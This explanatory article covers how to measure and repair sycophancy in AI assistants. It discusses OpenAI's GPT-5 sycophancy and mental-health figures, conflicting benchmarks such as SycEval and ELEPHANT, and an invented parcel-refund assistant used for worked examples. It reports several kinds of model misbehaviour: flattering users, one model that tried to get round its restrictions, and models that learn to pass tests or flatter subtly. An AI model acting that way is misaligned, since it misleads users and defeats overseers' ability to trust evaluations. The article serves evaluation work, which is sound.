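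3. Write test cases and a rubric. The company already has 300 false complaints. It adds 100 honest ones, so that an assistant that refuses everybody also fails.
4. Check the grader against people, who label a sample without seeing its verdicts.
5. Measure a baseline by running the old versions on the same cases.
6. Set a threshold before anybody sees the new version's score.
7. Keep some cases out of training. Engineers may use 100 of the false complaints to repair the assistant, but nobody trains on the other 200.
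8. Set a date to review the test, because customers will think of new things to claim.

Suppose the company blocks any version that accepts 18 or more of the 200 reserved complaints. The original assistant, which accepts 5%, would accept 10 on average and fail by chance about 1% of the time. The badly updated one would accept 60 on average and almost certainly fail. But a version that accepts 10%, twice the original rate, would still pass more than a quarter of the time. If the managers can't tolerate a doubling, they need a larger test or a stricter threshold.

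The clerk worried that the assistant accepts whatever customers tell it. The finished test covers only refunds for missing parcels, so an assistant that accepts a customer's false claim about customs rules would pass.

### What OpenAI measured after the GPT-4o update

In May 2025 OpenAI raised concerns beyond flattery, linking the update's behaviour to mental health risks, emotional over-reliance and risky actions. It also noted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

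By August, OpenAI had a score for how sycophantic a response is, which it describes in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that might provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster of GPT-5's two main models scored 0.052, and the model that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In an early A/B test, sycophancy was 69% less common with the faster model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

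The score on the fixed messages fell by 64% (from 0.145 to 0.052), close to the fall in real use. The similarity is encouraging because a model that had only learned the test messages wouldn't have improved so much with real users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar graders produced the reward and the later figures, all of these scores would leave out any flattery the graders missed. The system card doesn't include a rubric for sycophancy or compare that grader's judgments with people's. It does make this comparison for the fact-checking grader, which agreed with people 75% of the time.

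The new metric covered less than the original concern. OpenAI was still researching how to measure emotional dependence and distress, which it called important but apparently rare. The live figures also came from a random sample of responses, so they can't show what happens to someone who asks ChatGPT about the same bad plan every evening. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studies one such gradual effect by comparing an AI that affirms users' views with a neutral one.

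### Disagreement about what counts as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Although 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deferential language averaged 0.21.

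The average of all 106 ratings was very reliable (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's ratings were not (0.18). A company that asks one expert to write its rubric will therefore get a definition that many other experts would dispute.

Benchmarks differ in the same way. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model changes a factual answer when a user disputes it. But it ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models respond to requests for personal advice. GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, despite the fall OpenAI had measured.

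Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, checked how three benchmarks treat answers that are actually good:

| Benchmark | What it counts as sycophancy | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | An answer that becomes right or wrong after the user disputes it | Of 40 flagged exchanges, 9 were valid corrections and 11 were correct answers that the grader had marked wrong |
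| SYCON Bench | A change of side when the user keeps disagreeing | Of 25 conversations with a change of side, 14 were justified by new evidence |
| ELEPHANT | Validating the user's feelings, being indirect, or accepting the user's view of the situation | The validation score flagged all 50 warm replies with the right conclusion, and 48 of 50 that simply endorsed the user |

The SYCON Bench result is a little unfair, because that benchmark's own users never offer new evidence. The SycEval result depends heavily on the grader. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 of the 400 exchanges, while GPT-4o, the benchmark's original grader, flagged 93. Only 29 exchanges were flagged by both.

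*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that benchmarks like this use fixed templates for the user's objections, although earlier research found that phrasing a claim as a question substantially changes the result.

One remedy is to record whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a test that labels each of the user's claims for validity so that the grader doesn't penalise appropriate agreement.

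Pulipaka and colleagues instead score separately whether a model yields without good reason and whether it responds properly to what the user has said about their feelings and choices. In each of their benchmark's 500 scenarios, another model plays a user who sends five messages. Eight leading models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the scenarios about sycophancy. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test that stops after one reply would miss most of them.

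The separate scores showed a side effect. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have considered the prompt a great success. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making the model colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own rubric.

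These rates are weak evidence of how often the models flatter real users, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult and favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. The grader is fairly reliable by the standards of this field. On cases reserved for checking it, the grader agreed with people (0.63 and 0.66 on a form of kappa) slightly more than people agreed with each other (0.60 and 0.61).

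Since nobody has settled what sycophancy includes, an overseer should ask for separate scores with plain names. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, has separate measures of changing an answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image.

### Users in mental distress

Concern about how chatbots treat users in distress began with individual cases. Cheng (2025) wrote that, beyond isolated media reports of severe consequences, little was known about how widespread sycophancy was. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes their allegation that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months.

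Cases like this show what can go wrong but not how often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave estimates for three kinds of sign:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

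With the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025, 0.07% is 350,000 people.

OpenAI defined these signs in detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides. The figures depend on where the definitions draw the line. For suicide, the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

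Errors also matter because the signs are so rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 20,000, those mistakes would make up half of the 0.01% for psychosis or mania. OpenAI doesn't give the classifier's error rates, but it says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The estimates count people who seem to be in distress. They don't count how many of these people ChatGPT made worse, and many may have been unwell before they opened it. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI has caused a mental health crisis or that ChatGPT is harmless.

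OpenAI separately measured how well an updated GPT-5 responded. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, it had three results:

| Method | Compared with | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |
| Estimate from real use | GPT-5 from August | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 responses | GPT-4o | 39% |

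The clinicians used a different comparison, so their 39% doesn't contradict the other figures. All three support the same conclusion, though the automated test gives by far the most favourable result.

One reason may be that OpenAI's new tests for mental health and emotional reliance used cases that existing models handled badly, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains. Suppose two models are equally good, and each independently mishandles 10% of difficult conversations. On a test made only of conversations that the older model mishandled, it would score 0% and the newer one about 90%. The real improvement was probably large, given the other evidence, but the baseline of 27% partly reflects this selection.

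The clinicians told OpenAI that the new model responded more appropriately and consistently than earlier ones. They agreed with each other on 71–77% of the responses. If each clinician approved of 70% of the responses, two of them would agree 58% of the time by chance, so 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.38. The automated score of 92% therefore measures how well the model followed OpenAI's guide, as one grader applied it, and another group of clinicians might have written a different guide.

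Outside critics have asked for more than these scores. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* suggests asking companies whether they audit conversations with delusional content, how they use the results, and what they know about the effects on people's behaviour, decisions and well-being. OpenAI's figures describe what users and the model wrote, but not what happened to the users afterwards.

The figures also leave out much of what the Raine family alleges, because the lawsuit describes events over months and the figures cover only single messages and weeks. OpenAI tested long conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them. In another post, OpenAI says that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. The work it describes there covers self-harm and harm to others, so it would not cover a delusion that grows slowly without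 involving either.

The later deployment simulation study is less reassuring about emotional reliance. It found that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence about two and a half times as often in real use as the previous model. This figure isn't directly comparable with the October estimates, which counted attached users rather than bad responses. But it shows that a good result for one model doesn't guarantee the same for its successors.

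### Whether repairs reach the cause

Some critics think this process can mislead developers. If a developer turns each failure into a test and trains the model until it passes, the model may learn to pass those tests while the cause of the failures remains.

thezvi made this objection to OpenAI's handling of its long-running model, which had tried to get round its restrictions. OpenAI had trained the model to remember instructions better, but he doubted that forgetting was the real problem, because the model seemed to put finishing the task above its instructions. In his view, releasing models gradually works if it reveals the underlying fault. A company that only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb".

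*GPT-5s Are Alive* applies similar reasoning to sycophancy. A model that loses reward for obvious flattery may learn to flatter people without their noticing. The post calls less blatant flattery a large improvement for now, but predicts that the approach will fail in the long run.

In its report on the long-running model, OpenAI had already claimed that better scores on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. That would answer the objection well, but the company hasn't published the rates behind the claim.

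An overseer can tell a narrow repair from a deeper one by testing progressively further from the training cases. Suppose the parcel company trains its faulty assistant on 100 false complaints. These invented figures show how often it might accept a false claim afterwards:

| Test | Before the repair | If it learned only the training cases | If it learned to check claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 complaints used in training | 30% | 2% | 2% |
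| The 200 reserved complaints | 30% | 25% | 3% |
| False claims about damaged goods | 30% | 30% | 6% |
| Missing-parcel claims from real customers | 30% | 27% | 4% |

The two explanations predict the same result for the training cases but different results in every other row. The assistant might also learn a rule that works only for missing parcels. It would then do well with the reserved complaints and real customers, but still accept 30% of the false claims about damaged goods. The company should therefore invent some new kinds of false claim after the repair and not show them to the engineers who made the repair.

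GPT-5 became less sycophantic with real users, which suggests that it learned more than a list of test messages. But it still has problems on ELEPHANT, so the repair doesn't seem to have fixed every form of sycophancy.

Neither result rules out subtle flattery, since a grader may miss it for the same reasons that users do. *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes a better check, which doesn't require judging tone. The model sees the two sides of the same personal conflict separately and must say each time whether the person telling the story is in the wrong. If it says neither person is in the wrong, it is siding with whoever is talking, even if it sounds balanced.

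Pulipaka and colleagues also argue that there is no established way to fix sycophancy in training yet, because even carefully filtered training data can produce it. They ask developers not to use their grader as a reward or as a filter for training data, because a model would then learn to score well on it, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

### When to retire a measure

A test stops being useful for comparing models when all of them pass it. OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for prohibited content. The company said the test no longer showed small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing the results and use a harder set with longer conversations instead. An old test is still worth running privately, because a sudden failure on easy cases would be a clear warning.

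A test also loses its value if its cases get into the training data. To check for this, an overseer can write new cases to the same specification and compare the scores. If a model passes 98% of the old cases and 80% of equally difficult new ones, she should stop relying on the old ones. Even a benchmark whose makers ask people not to train on it can end up in training data. Pulipaka and colleagues published all 500 of their scenarios, so a developer could include them by accident.

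The hardest case to notice is a score that no longer matches what people find in the transcripts. Every three months, the parcel company could have somebody read 100 conversations that its grader has passed. If she finds 2 bad refunds in the first batch and 10 in a later one, the assistant is probably giving in to customers in a new way that the rubric doesn't describe. The company should then go back to collecting examples.

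An overseer who replaces a test or its grader should run both the old and new versions on the same responses at least once. Otherwise, a change in the measurement can look like a change in the model. In an experiment with SycEval, switching the grader from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered the measured sycophancy rate from 23% to 10% on the same answers.
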